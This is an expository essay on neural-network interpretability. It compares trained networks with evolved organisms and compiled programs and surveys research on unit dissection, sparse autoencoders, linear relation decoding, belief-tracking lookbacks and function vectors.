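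Their account also suggests a reason trained networks could be harder to study than organisms. When two traits have to match, a random mutation will rarely change both correctly, so a species evolves more easily if its parts adjust to one another as the body grows. Blood vessels, for instance, grow in response to signals from cells that need oxygen. Parts that adjust in this way can change fairly independently. Gradient descent changes all the weights in the same step, so it can adjust two dependent parts together, which makes it less necessary to keep them separate. A trained network may therefore be more tangled than an organism, though this is only an argument, and Kaznatcheev and Kording do not make it.

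The premise that there is no designer holds only for the parts of a network, where nobody can say why a particular unit exists. Engineers chose the layout, the training examples and the measure of error, and they can explain those choices. A biologist has no comparable record of what selection favoured in an extinct animal.

Networks have turned out to be more orderly than the premise about understanding might suggest. Bau's early measurements showed that single units match human concepts better than random mixtures of units do. In a talk at Oxford in October 2021, he called the reason for this an unanswered mathematical question. Something in training favours this order, at least in the image networks he studied, although nobody set out to produce it.

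### What complete access allows

In the same talk, Bau pointed out that neuroscientists struggle to determine whether single neurons or whole populations carry meaning, because they cannot monitor every neuron in a brain. Researchers can monitor every neuron in an artificial network. They can also replay a run exactly, make a thousand copies of the network and damage each one differently, and save the weights at any moment of training. Biologists can do some of this with some organisms, for example by freezing bacteria and reviving them later, but they cannot do all of it with any animal.

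Two studies of machines that people already understand suggest that access like this may not lead to an explanation as soon as a biologist might expect.

### The broken radio

Yuri Lazebnik, who studied apoptosis (the process by which cells kill themselves) at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, suspected a flaw in how biologists approach problems. His field published about 10,000 papers a year, yet the more facts it collected, the less its members seemed to understand. A school mathematics teacher had once advised him to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, so in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002) he imagined his colleagues trying to repair his wife's old transistor radio. The radio had about a hundred components, roughly as many as there are molecules in a reasonably complex cell signalling pathway.

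The imaginary biologists start by buying many identical working radios. They open them and sort the components by shape and colour. Then they remove components one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles and study the ones that break. A lucky researcher finds that removing one wire stops the music, and traces the wire to a long extendable object, evidently the aerial. The biologists name it the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory then discovers a graphite object that some radios need instead, and names it the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone finds the switch that selects which object the radio uses.

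The biologists eventually catalogue every component, every connection and the effect of every removal. This lets them repair a radio with a burnt-out component, because the burnt part looks different from the same part in a working radio, but they cannot repair a radio whose adjustable components are out of tune, because each component looks normal and is connected correctly.

The lamp network can have the same kind of fault. If the weight on B is −1 instead of −2, the lamp lights when both switches are up, but A and B have the same activations as in the working network in all four cases. Comparing only these activations would not reveal the fault.

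Lazebnik blamed the language of biology. Biologists draw a favourite protein in the middle of a page and connect it to everything else with arrows. Engineers draw circuit diagrams, which follow fixed rules and give the value of each component, so any engineer can read one, recognise a familiar module such as an amplifier, and calculate what the circuit will do. Lazebnik anticipated the objection that cells are too complex for this, and replied that a method that fails on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complicated one.

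The essay is a satire about imaginary researchers, so it is not evidence of how real ones would do. Its remedy, a standard quantitative language, also helps less with networks than with cells, because a network's weights and layout already specify every calculation exactly. Researchers still lack the engineer's knowledge of modules. A repairer recognises an amplifier because people have been designing amplifiers for a century, but nobody has a comparable catalogue of the modules in language models.

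### The microprocessor

Fifteen years later, Jonas and Kording carried out a real experiment of this kind. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I, and treated the nearly identical chip in the Atari games console as the same processor. Another team had already dissolved the casing, photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the connections among its 3,510 main transistors. A simulation based on this map could output the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

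Students of electrical engineering know what a good explanation of such a chip looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out by changing small stores of data called registers. An arithmetic unit adds numbers using adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether their methods would lead towards this description.

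An algorithm first grouped the chip's transistors by their connections and found what looked like several types, including ones that hold data from one step to the next. The groups had some basis, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the grouping did not show how the chip computes.

Then they forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Damaging any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and damaging any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for just one. (These published figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors perform simple operations such as addition, which one game happened to need during start-up and another did not, so it would be careless to conclude that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors.

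Even the lamp network can mislead someone in this way. Without A, the lamp stays off in all four cases, which is wrong only when exactly one switch is up. This makes it look as if A detects when exactly one switch is up, but A counts how many switches are up and is most active when both are.

The other methods also produced results that looked like neuroscience:

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
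|---|---|---|
| Relating each transistor's activity to the brightness of the last pixel | A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels | None of the five examples was directly related to brightness |
| Comparing the activity of 64 transistors | Weak correlations between pairs, but strong coordination overall | Very simple interactions can produce this pattern |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
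| Testing whether one region's past helps predict another's future | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator | In Pitfall, the test missed the influence in the other direction |
| Reducing all the activity to six combined signals | Signals that followed the clock and the switch between reading and writing | The chip does use both, but they reveal little about how it processes information |

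Several of these findings were true, but even with complete data they did not combine into an account of instructions, registers and adders. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had written that an engineer who has drawn a radio's circuit diagram understands the radio and can reproduce what it does. The chip's complete diagram was enough to reproduce its behaviour, but the neuroscience methods could not explain that behaviour from the diagram. Anyone who downloads a language model's weights is in a similar position.

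The experiment was not entirely fair to neuroscientists. A real laboratory would have designed another experiment around the signal that followed the clock, but Jonas and Kording ran each method largely on its own, in what they called a naive way. The three games also used much of the chip at once. They suggested that lesions would have revealed much more if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known that chips contain them.

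Interpretability researchers can already control their inputs in this way. In causal tracing, for example, the clean and corrupted runs differ only in the noise on the subject's name. Trained networks also tolerate damage better than the chip does. Forcing one transistor on stopped every game in 44% of cases, whereas switching off 20 random units of Bau's image generator left the quality of its pictures almost unchanged. A change caused by switching off 20 chosen units is therefore more informative than a broken game. But such a network may also have spare parts that hide what a removed unit was doing.

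The lesson from the chip applies more strongly to methods that look only for units whose activity follows some concept. Bau's earliest measurements were of this kind, and he later added interventions.

### Testing the methods on artificial networks

Jonas and Kording recommended testing the methods of neuroscience on the processor. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed artificial networks for the same purpose. She argued that neuroscientists rely on a common set of tools but have little evidence that these tools find what matters. Artificial networks resemble brains at least roughly, can learn complex tasks, and let researchers observe and change everything inside them.

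Lindsay and Bau developed the proposal together in *Testing methods of neural systems understanding* (2023), where they asked what the exercise would show about networks, brains and, most importantly in their view, the tools themselves. Their proposal turns the processor study's discouraging result into a research programme, in which researchers test methods on systems they can fully observe to find out which ones mislead them before trusting those methods on a brain.

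An artificial network is more like a brain than a games chip is, but engineers already know how the chip works, so they can check a method's findings against that knowledge. With a network, researchers have to judge a method in other ways, such as by whether it predicts what will happen when they change the network.

Lindsay's own group has supplied an example, which she described to The Transmitter in *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?*. The group looked for "grandmother neurons", which respond only to one person or thing, and found units in an image network that were active only when certain objects were present. When the researchers traced the flow of information, these units turned out to be selective by accident and to have nothing to do with the network's ability to recognise things. A neuroscientist who had recorded the same responses in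 a brain might well have reported finding an object detector.

*Much Easier Said Than Done* describes a similar failure involving linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to read information from activations. The probes ranked highly selective units as the most important, but switching those units off reduced performance only slightly, and only in some cases. Other units may have been able to do the same job, so the result does not prove that the selective units were unused. It does show that a probe's ranking is a poor guide to how much performance a network will lose when units are switched off.

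In Bau's image generators, by contrast, switching off the units tied to people or curtains removed most of the people or curtains from the images. A selective unit can be essential or idle, and researchers cannot tell which from recordings alone.

Artificial networks have sometimes given neuroscientists useful hints about the brain. The human visual cortex has areas that respond mainly to faces, and Katharina Dobs, a psychologist at the University of Giessen, wanted to know whether experience alone could produce such specialisation. According to The Transmitter, her team trained a network with more than 100 million adjustable numbers to recognise 450 types of object and the faces of 1,700 celebrities. Damaging some units impaired recognition of only faces or only objects, while damaging an early layer impaired both equally. The team then trained the network to sort foods. They expected no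 units to specialise in food, because nobody had found areas that did so in the brain, but some units did. Other teams have since found areas specialised for food in the human brain.

This shows that training can produce specialisation without any built-in plan for it, but not that the brain's areas arose in the same way. Researchers often treat a network's success in reproducing recordings from real neurons as evidence that it models the brain. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) questioned such inferences in *System Identification of Neural Systems*. They found that similarity scores have limits in identifying the larger features of a system's architecture, since systems with different designs can respond alike.

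### Leftovers and by-products

Biologists have long argued about parts that seem to have a purpose. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin compared such parts to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces between the arches that hold up a dome. A dome on rounded arches leaves these spaces whether or not anyone decorates them, but the mosaics in St Mark's fit them so well that a visitor may think the architect made the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin accused their colleagues of inventing a purpose for every trait of an organism when many traits are by-products.

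A network could easily acquire such a part. The lamp network could have an extra unit, C = max(0, x − y), with a weight of zero in the output. C is active only when the first switch is up and the second is down, so it looks like a detector for that position, but it has no effect on the lamp. If the output is exactly right in all four cases, the error is zero and so is its slope for every weight, so training leaves C unchanged. But many training procedures also penalize large weights, which would gradually shrink C, much as evolution may shrink an organ that takes energy to maintain.

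Naomi Saphra, then a researcher at New York University, applied this concern to her own field in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in the online magazine The Gradient. Her title refers to methods that examine only the finished network and ignore how it developed. She opens with the example that Europeans thought for centuries that a bird raising a cuckoo chick was being a good Christian host. Once people considered how the cuckoo's habits had evolved, the host bird looked more like the victim of a trick.

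Saphra suggests several ways training history could produce a structure that misleads researchers. A feature might be vestigial, like the human tailbone, if it was useful early in training but is no longer used. Language models, for example, first behave as if they were predicting each word from the few words before it, and learn more sophisticated patterns later. A feature might also have been needed only so that another could develop, as animals had to sense light before they could evolve complex eyes. Or it might never have done anything, like much of the DNA in the human genome.

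One of Saphra's examples concerns grammar. Researchers had found that words close together in a sentence's grammatical tree have similar representations in a language model, and concluded that the model groups words by grammar. But words such as "football" and "match" also often appear together, so the model might just have learned which words tend to occur together. Both explanations fit the finished network. Saphra finds the grammatical explanation more convincing for some models because of how they learn. Early in training they represent mainly local relations, and they learn longer-distance relations more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases.

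### Following classifiers through training

Saphra and her co-authors nearly told a just-so story themselves. They had fine-tuned text classifiers many times, changing only the random numbers, and found that the resulting models fell into distinct clusters that generalised differently to new kinds of text.

The models were clustered by whether a low-error path connected them. One way to check for such a path is to mix two models' weights in various proportions and test whether the mixtures still work. In the lamp network, swapping the positions of A and B gives another network that works equally well. Averaging the weights of the two versions gives a network whose lamp never lights, so there is a high-error barrier between them. However, the two lamp networks use the same method, whereas the clusters of text classifiers also differed in how they generalised.

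The researchers suspected that each training run got trapped in one region and learned the strategy that prevailed there. But one cluster might just be an earlier stage of the other, in which case some runs were slower and would catch up. The researchers could not tell from the finished models which explanation was right.

The researchers looked at versions of the models saved during training. Models near the centre of either cluster became more strongly connected to the rest of their cluster as training went on, which supported the idea that they were trapped. Some other models moved to the cluster that generalised better, so the explanation did not hold for every model. The researchers would have missed these exceptions if they had looked only at the final weights.

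Saphra's title makes her position sound more extreme than it is. She accepts that some simple claims, such as that a particular neuron responds to a particular property, can be made without studying a network's history. She also says that claims about causes require experiments as well as observations of training. A finished network's behaviour depends only on its present weights, not on how training produced them. History is more useful for explaining why a structure exists and for choosing between explanations that fit the finished network equally well.

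A network's training history is easy to check when someone has saved the intermediate versions, as the makers of the Pythia language models did. For most commercial models, outsiders lack these versions, much like a biologist without fossils.

### The compiled program

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its interpretability research, proposed another comparison, between a trained network and a compiled program, in his 2022 essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. A programmer writes source code with names and comments. A compiler translates it into a binary, a long string of instructions for the processor, and usually drops the names and comments. Security researchers who want to know what a binary does have to work backwards, which is called reverse engineering.

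In Olah's comparison, a network's weights correspond to a program's binary, and its architecture to the processor that runs it. The activations are the contents of memory while the program runs, and a feature is a variable in that memory. Just as someone reverse-engineering a binary has to work out which parts of memory hold which variables, a researcher studying a network has to find the directions in its activations that carry separate pieces of information.

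The comparison fails in one important way, because nobody wrote source code for the network. A compiled payroll program began as readable source code, and even if that code is lost, a patient enough expert can recover something equivalent. A network's learned program may never have had a readable form, and Olah does not claim that it did. He had also compared circuits research to the first use of microscopes in earlier work, so he evidently considers the two comparisons compatible.

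### Anthropic's use of the biological picture

Olah also co-authored *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic's researchers took the biological comparison as their theme. They wrote that evolution produces intricate organisms from simple principles, and that simple training algorithms likewise produce intricate mechanisms inside language models.

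They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own models. To make it easier to interpret, they built a substitute model that replaced the MLPs with features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, they then drew a graph of which features influenced which others in producing the answer.

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answered Austin. It might have memorised a direct link between the two cities, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The graph showed features for Texas between the two cities, which suggested that the model took the intermediate step. To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead, and the model answered Sacramento.

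The swap is strong evidence that the model uses the intermediate step, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced Sacramento. But the graph also contained a weaker, direct path from Dallas to Austin. The model seems to have both worked out the answer and partly memorised it.

The researchers reported that their graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. The graphs also describe the substitute, not the original model, so each finding needs a test in the original like the one with California.

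### Where the two pictures disagree

Both pictures lead researchers to experiment on networks, but they create different expectations about the results.

| Question | Like a compiled program | Like an evolved organism |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a short, exact description? | Yes, equivalent to the lost source code | Possibly not, or only one with many exceptions |
| How does the system reach an answer? | Usually by one route | Often by several overlapping routes |
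| How common are idle parts? | Rare, since compilers remove much useless code | Common |
| What if training starts again with different random numbers? | The same program, stored in different places | Perhaps a different strategy for the same task |
| How useful is the training history? | Not very, because the code is enough | Useful for explaining why a part exists |

Comparing a trained network to a compiled program works best for small tasks with exact rules, such as the ones for which MIPS turned a network into Python code. The two routes from Dallas to Austin look more like biology, as do the selective units that Lindsay's group found to be idle. But ordinary software also contains duplicate routines and code that nobody uses any more, and biology has some exact rules. For example, the table that translates three-letter stretches of DNA into amino acids holds with few exceptions in nearly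 all living things.

The question about starting again is perhaps the easiest of these to study. An engineer can train a small network a hundred times from different random numbers and compare the results, whereas biologists can rerun evolution only with organisms that breed very quickly, such as bacteria. Saphra's classifiers support the biological prediction, since they generalised in different ways despite being trained on the same task and data. But they were fine-tuned text classifiers, and few organisations could afford to repeat the full training of a leading language model even twice.

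## What a science of network internals would have to explain

Engineers know what an explanation of a games chip should contain, but researchers have no agreed list for neural networks. In 2024, Bau set the field three puzzles that outline one. They concern the vectors a network computes with, each of which is the list of activations at one layer for one position in a text or picture. Researchers would have to explain what information a vector holds, how the network maps one vector to another, and how vectors travel along pathways that together form an algorithm.

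For the hallway lamp, the answers are the vector (A, B), the weights 1 and −2 that map it to the output, and the rule of counting the switches and cancelling the count when it reaches two. For large networks, researchers have only partial answers, and Bau expected them to find better abstractions eventually.

### What single units respond to

Network dissection, the method in the group's 2017 paper, scores how well a unit in an image network matches a visual concept. Bau and his co-authors applied it in four steps:

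1. They gathered pictures in which people had labelled colours, textures, materials, objects, parts of objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel.
2. They ran the network on every picture and recorded where each unit was active. This gave a coarse map, which they enlarged to the size of the picture.
3. They marked the places where the unit's activation was in its own top 0.5%.
4. They compared the marked region with the pixels that carried each of 1,197 labels.

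The score is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either. If a unit marks 400 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 300, and 200 are in both, the score is 200/500, or 0.4. The researchers counted a unit as a detector if it scored above 0.04, a lenient threshold. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. They also asked people to check the labels. In the last convolutional layer of the image classifier AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for units that people could interpret, compared with 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

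If most directions in a layer's activations matched some concept, a match between a unit and a concept could be unremarkable. To test this, the researchers also scored random mixtures of units, which they made by rotating the activations. Suppose one unit responds to snow and another to trees. After a 45-degree rotation, the new units respond to (snow + trees)/√2 and (trees − snow)/√2. The next layer could undo the rotation exactly, so the network can classify pictures just as well, but neither new unit matches snow or trees.

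When Bau and his co-authors randomly rotated the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it less. These results contradicted an earlier report that single units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of them. A training technique called batch normalisation also greatly reduced the number of matching units, although the network's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

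A match between a unit and a concept does not show that the network uses the unit. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested this in a classifier that sorted pictures into 365 kinds of scene. One of its units responded to aeroplanes, though the training labels included only scenes such as "airfield" and "runway". The unit's overlap score was 0.09, yet a threshold on its activation distinguished aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy in a different set of pictures (chance was 50%).

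The researchers then switched off the four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts, which responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Switching off the top 20 units lowered it to 53.5%, close to chance, but hardly changed accuracy over all scenes. When they kept only those 20 and switched off the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. Results for the other scenes were similar on average. Units that mattered for many kinds of scene also tended to match human concepts better than units that mattered for one or none.

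Network dissection can find only concepts that someone has labelled. It also scores each unit separately, so it works less well when a network spreads a concept over several units or uses one unit for several concepts.

### More features than units

A layer can represent more features than it has units if few of them are active at once, which researchers call superposition. For example, two units can represent three features with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. A feature is read by multiplying the layer's vector by the feature's direction, number by number, and adding the products. If only the first feature is active, the vector is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The max(0, …) step turns the negative readings into zeros, which gives the correct result. If the first two features are both active, their directions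 add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are about 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so later layers receive both features at half strength.

The first unit's activation changes with all three features, so its activation alone would not show which feature was present. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels in advance and can have more dictionary entries than the layer has units, so in principle it can recover all three directions. Sometimes it works very well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a feature that was more accurate than the official labels in a test of whether sentences were acceptable English.

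They also list serious problems. Researchers can test a dictionary of features by replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's approximation and letting the model continue. When OpenAI researchers did this to GPT-4 using 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The approximation's errors can be partly predicted from the original activations, so the autoencoder seems to miss something systematic.

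The dictionary also depends on the text used to train it. Autoencoders trained on general text usually lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on conversations had one. Making the dictionary larger reduces the error, but a dictionary with a separate entry for every example would explain nothing. A list of features also leaves out their arrangement, which seems to reflect their meaning.

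Results since then have not settled the matter. In the 2026 benchmarks, sparse autoencoders helped auditing agents little in *AuditBench* and did not improve their predictions in *Pando*. But OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that affected two kinds of bad behaviour. For now, sparse autoencoders are a good source of guesses about what a vector holds, but researchers have to test each guess by changing the feature.

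Vectors can also hold information about later words. In a 2023 study described on his home page, Bau and his colleagues used a single vector from a language model to predict the token two places ahead with more than 48% accuracy. A list of features that describes only the current word would leave out this information.

### How one vector becomes another

When a language model completes "Miles Davis plays the", many layers lie between its vector for Miles Davis and the word "trumpet". Meng and colleagues had located an early step, in which the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied the later step that reads out the requested fact. For one relation at a time, such as "plays the instrument", they tried to replace all the remaining layers with a single formula:

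**o** ≈ βW**s** + **b**

Here **s** is the vector at the last token of the subject's name, in a middle layer, and **o** is the vector in the last layer, which determines the next word. W is a table of slopes, the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of **o** changes as the j-th number of **s** changes. The constant **b** makes the formula fit the examples. The researchers measured the slopes for eight subjects and averaged them. The measured slopes were too small to account for the changes in **o**, so the researchers multiplied them by a number β greater than 1.

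A function's slope at one point is usually a poor guide to its values far away. The slope of x² at x = 3 is 6, and a straight line with that slope through that point gives 9.6 at x = 3.1, close to the true value of 9.61. At x = 5 it gives 21 instead of 25. If slopes measured on eight musicians also work for other musicians, the layers must be acting almost like a straight line for that relation, even though they contain many nonlinear steps.

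Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts, mainly in the language model GPT-J. They counted the formula as right when it gave the same first token as the full model. It was right for a majority of subjects in 48% of the relations. It did much worse when they applied it to the numbers for the subject's name before the early layers had processed them. The early layers therefore do work that a linear formula cannot reproduce, and the later layers often only read out the result.

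For some relations, no linear formula worked. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the methods the researchers tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time. They suggest there may be too many possible names to encode this way at a single layer.

The researchers ran the formula backwards to check whether the model uses the information that the formula describes. If Miles Davis gives "trumpet" and Cat Stevens gives "guitar", the inverse of W can be used to estimate how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the formula gives "guitar". The researchers made this change in the real model and checked whether its answer changed too. Across relations, these changes tended to succeed more often when the formula better matched the model's ordinary answers, with a correlation of 0.84 when the researchers chose the layer that suited the changes best.

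The formula can also show that a vector holds a fact the model does not output. The researchers wrote prompts that stated a false claim twice, such as that the capital of England was Oslo, and then began the sentence again. On 11,891 of these prompts, GPT-J ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time. The formula, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked it first 54% of the time and in the top three 71%.

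Researchers are still investigating why the formula works for some relations and not others. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) found the same spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. The formula matched the model's answers for 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. The researchers then measured slopes with the neutral prompt "is known for", which gave their method no information about the relation they wanted to predict. Across 28 relations, the formula tended to succeed more often when this method ranked the model's answers higher (a correlation of 0.74). A relation seems easy to decode mainly when its answer is already prominent in the vector for the subject.

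One exception is whether a first name is male or female. Few people are known for this, but the formula does well because it has only two answers to choose from. Another is which university a person attended. The formula does better than expected here, but for 54 of 91 people the model's first token was just "University". A formula can therefore score well on tests that check only the first token while capturing very little knowledge, and this applies to the 2023 results as well.

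In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published a paper on a shared workspace of representations that a model can put into words. Its main tool, the Jacobian lens, is closely related to Hernandez and colleagues' formula. According to Rohweder and colleagues, the lens averages the slopes over many prompts and output positions, instead of over examples of one relation, and leaves out the constant. Researchers can then apply it to any vector to look for words the model is ready to output. A workspace shared by many parts of a network would connect Bau's first question to his third, because the same information would be available to many pathways. But because the lens is designed to detect words, it can miss information that affects a model's behaviour but is never ready for output.

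Even where the formula works well, it summarises what many layers do together and does not show which weights do it. Sharkey and colleagues see the same gap across the field, where researchers have mostly studied the structure of activations and paid little attention to how the weights compute it.

### Tracking what characters believe

The third question concerns algorithms. An attention head forms a vector called a query at the current token and compares it with a vector called a key at each earlier token. Where the two vectors match well, the head copies information from the earlier token to the current one.

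*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced a sequence of such steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using short stories like this one: Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what Bob believes it contains, because nothing in the story shows that he saw Carla fill it.

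Prakash and colleagues found that the model tracks characters' beliefs in a way closer to a program's use of pointers, which are data that give the location of other data, than to a separate list for each character. The model gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, a pattern of activations that marks it as first or second. To retrieve the answer, the model first uses the IDs for Carla and the cup to find the ID of the drink that belongs with them, "second drink". It then uses that ID to find the word "coffee". The researchers call each step a lookback.

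| Layers | Tokens | What the activations hold |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Characters and containers in the story | Their ordering IDs |
| 33–38 | Drinks | The IDs of the matching character and container, and the drink's own ID |
| 34–52 | Last token of the prompt | The ID of the right drink |
| From 56 | Last token of the prompt | The drink itself |

The best evidence comes from a second story with new drinks and the order reversed, in which Carla fills the cup with tea before Bob fills the bottle. The answer about Carla's cup is now "tea", which is the first drink. The researchers copied the activations at the last token of this story into the run on the original story. When they copied them after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so the last token held the drink itself by then. But when they copied them between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer". This is the wrong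 answer to both stories, but it is what an ID meaning "first drink" would retrieve from the original one.

Another test used two versions of a story that differed only in sentence order. The researchers swapped the activations of the two drinks without changing the question. Between layers 33 and 38, the swap made the model choose the other drink, as expected if those activations hold both the drink's ID and the IDs of the character and container that go with it.

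When a story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model seems to create another ID for the sentence about who can see whom and use it to fetch information about Carla. Copying that sentence's activations from a story in which Bob can see Carla changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only between layers 10 and 23. Copying the activations of the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, copying both sets of activations worked, but copying either alone did not. A lookback would produce this pattern, because changing only the pointer or only the matching ID leaves them without a match. With only two characters, the researchers could not determine exactly what information the model fetches, though it appears to be Carla's ordering ID.

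The visibility results matter because the simplest stories do not really test an understanding of belief. To answer the question about Carla's cup, a model only needs to track who filled what. The stories also follow fixed templates, and the main tests used 80 whose questions the model had answered correctly. Prakash and colleagues found the mechanism in two other language models and in a different set of stories, but it may be only one of several ways that models handle more complicated beliefs. They also say their findings describe computation and are not evidence of conscious reasoning.

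### Tasks that fit in a vector

A language model given the list "hot: cold, big: small, fast:" will often continue with "slow", even without being told to write opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the activations that determine which task the model does. They averaged each attention head's output over many lists for the same task. Then they gave the model lists with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

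In GPT-J, they chose the ten attention heads, out of 448, with the largest average effect over all the tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs for that task. They tested the vector by adding it to the activations at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the network. The table shows the average percentage accuracy over six tasks, such as writing opposites and naming capitals.

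| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2 | 83.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase like "The word 'x' means", GPT-J gave the word's opposite 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it. But the vectors had little effect when Todd and colleagues added them in late layers. A function vector therefore seems to select a task that later layers perform, much as a program can pass the name of a function to another part of the code.

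These accuracies are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested only questions that the model could answer after seeing ten correct examples. On 34 additional tasks, GPT-J scored 46.1% without examples. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes a simpler way to find function vectors, based on how far each head's output differs from an average. This method needs one run per prompt and no shuffled lists.

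A more specific kind of instruction defines what the model should look for. Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a list of objects followed by a request to find the fruit. Certain heads in the middle layers attended to the fruit. The researchers then copied these heads' queries into a run where the model had to find a vehicle in a different list. The heads attended to the fruit in the new list, and the model usually chose it. The query thus encoded the test "is this a fruit?" separately from any particular fruit.

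Copying the query of a single head was often too weak to change the answer because other heads compensated, so the researchers used training to choose a small set of heads to change together. With this set, the transfer worked in 86.3% of cases for types of object. The mechanism handles many kinds of meaning but not sound. The same heads worked in 83.6% of cases for finding a person by profession, but in only 50.4% for nationality and 4.1% for words that rhyme.

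The order of the prompt also matters. If the request comes before the list, copying the queries has much less effect. The model can then check each item as it reads it and store the result with the item, so it has less need to search the list afterwards. Programmers make the same distinction between eager evaluation, which computes a result in advance, and lazy evaluation, which waits until the result is needed.

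Models also copy text by two routes. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. On his home page, Bau describes a 2025 study in which he and his colleagues distinguished token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meanings of whole words. The two work together when a model copies ordinary text, and concept induction heads also help it translate.

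If the two routes are separate, switching off each kind of head should cause a different failure. A model without its token heads should have trouble copying a random password but could still convey the meaning of a sentence. A model without its concept heads should have more trouble with translation than with copying the password.

### How mechanisms arise and change

A complete answer to Bau's three questions would describe a network as it is now, but need not explain how it got that way. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as being able to predict its behaviour. They would like to predict when a model will learn a particular ability, which requires some knowledge of training. Training history can also help researchers choose between explanations, as Saphra argues.

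In the AlexNet that Bau and colleagues studied in 2017, units that matched objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 of the usual 300,000 training steps. The researchers saw no sign that these units had matched textures first. In a 2025 study that Prakash and colleagues cite, a transformer trained on simple symbolic programs learned to track variables in three phases, starting with crude shortcuts and ending with a systematic mechanism. The two studies suggest different patterns of development, but they involve different kinds of network and cannot establish a general rule.

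Fine-tuning is easier to study because researchers often have the model from before and after. In the entity-tracking study that Bau summarises, the strictest test was exchanging activations between the two versions of the model, because circuits that do the same job can encode information too differently to use each other's activations. The two versions' encodings were compatible. The study does not explain how the original training built the circuit.

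What a model learns also depends on the task. In another study on the home page, *In-Context Algebra* (2026), Bau and his colleagues trained transformers on sequences whose tokens had no fixed meaning, and the models had to work out what each one stood for. The models developed symbolic methods rather than the geometric representations that other researchers had found in models that work with numbers. A theory of how mechanisms arise would have to predict which kind of solution a given task produces.

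### Whether different models share mechanisms

If every model had its own mechanisms, researchers would have to start again with each new release. Most of the results above held in more than one model. Todd and colleagues found function vectors in models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, and Prakash and colleagues found lookbacks in models from two different developers. Sharma and colleagues also report results for Gemma, a Google model. But these are all transformers trained on large amounts of text, so their similarities might come from the design, the data or both. Sharkey and colleagues list studying other model families as an open problem.

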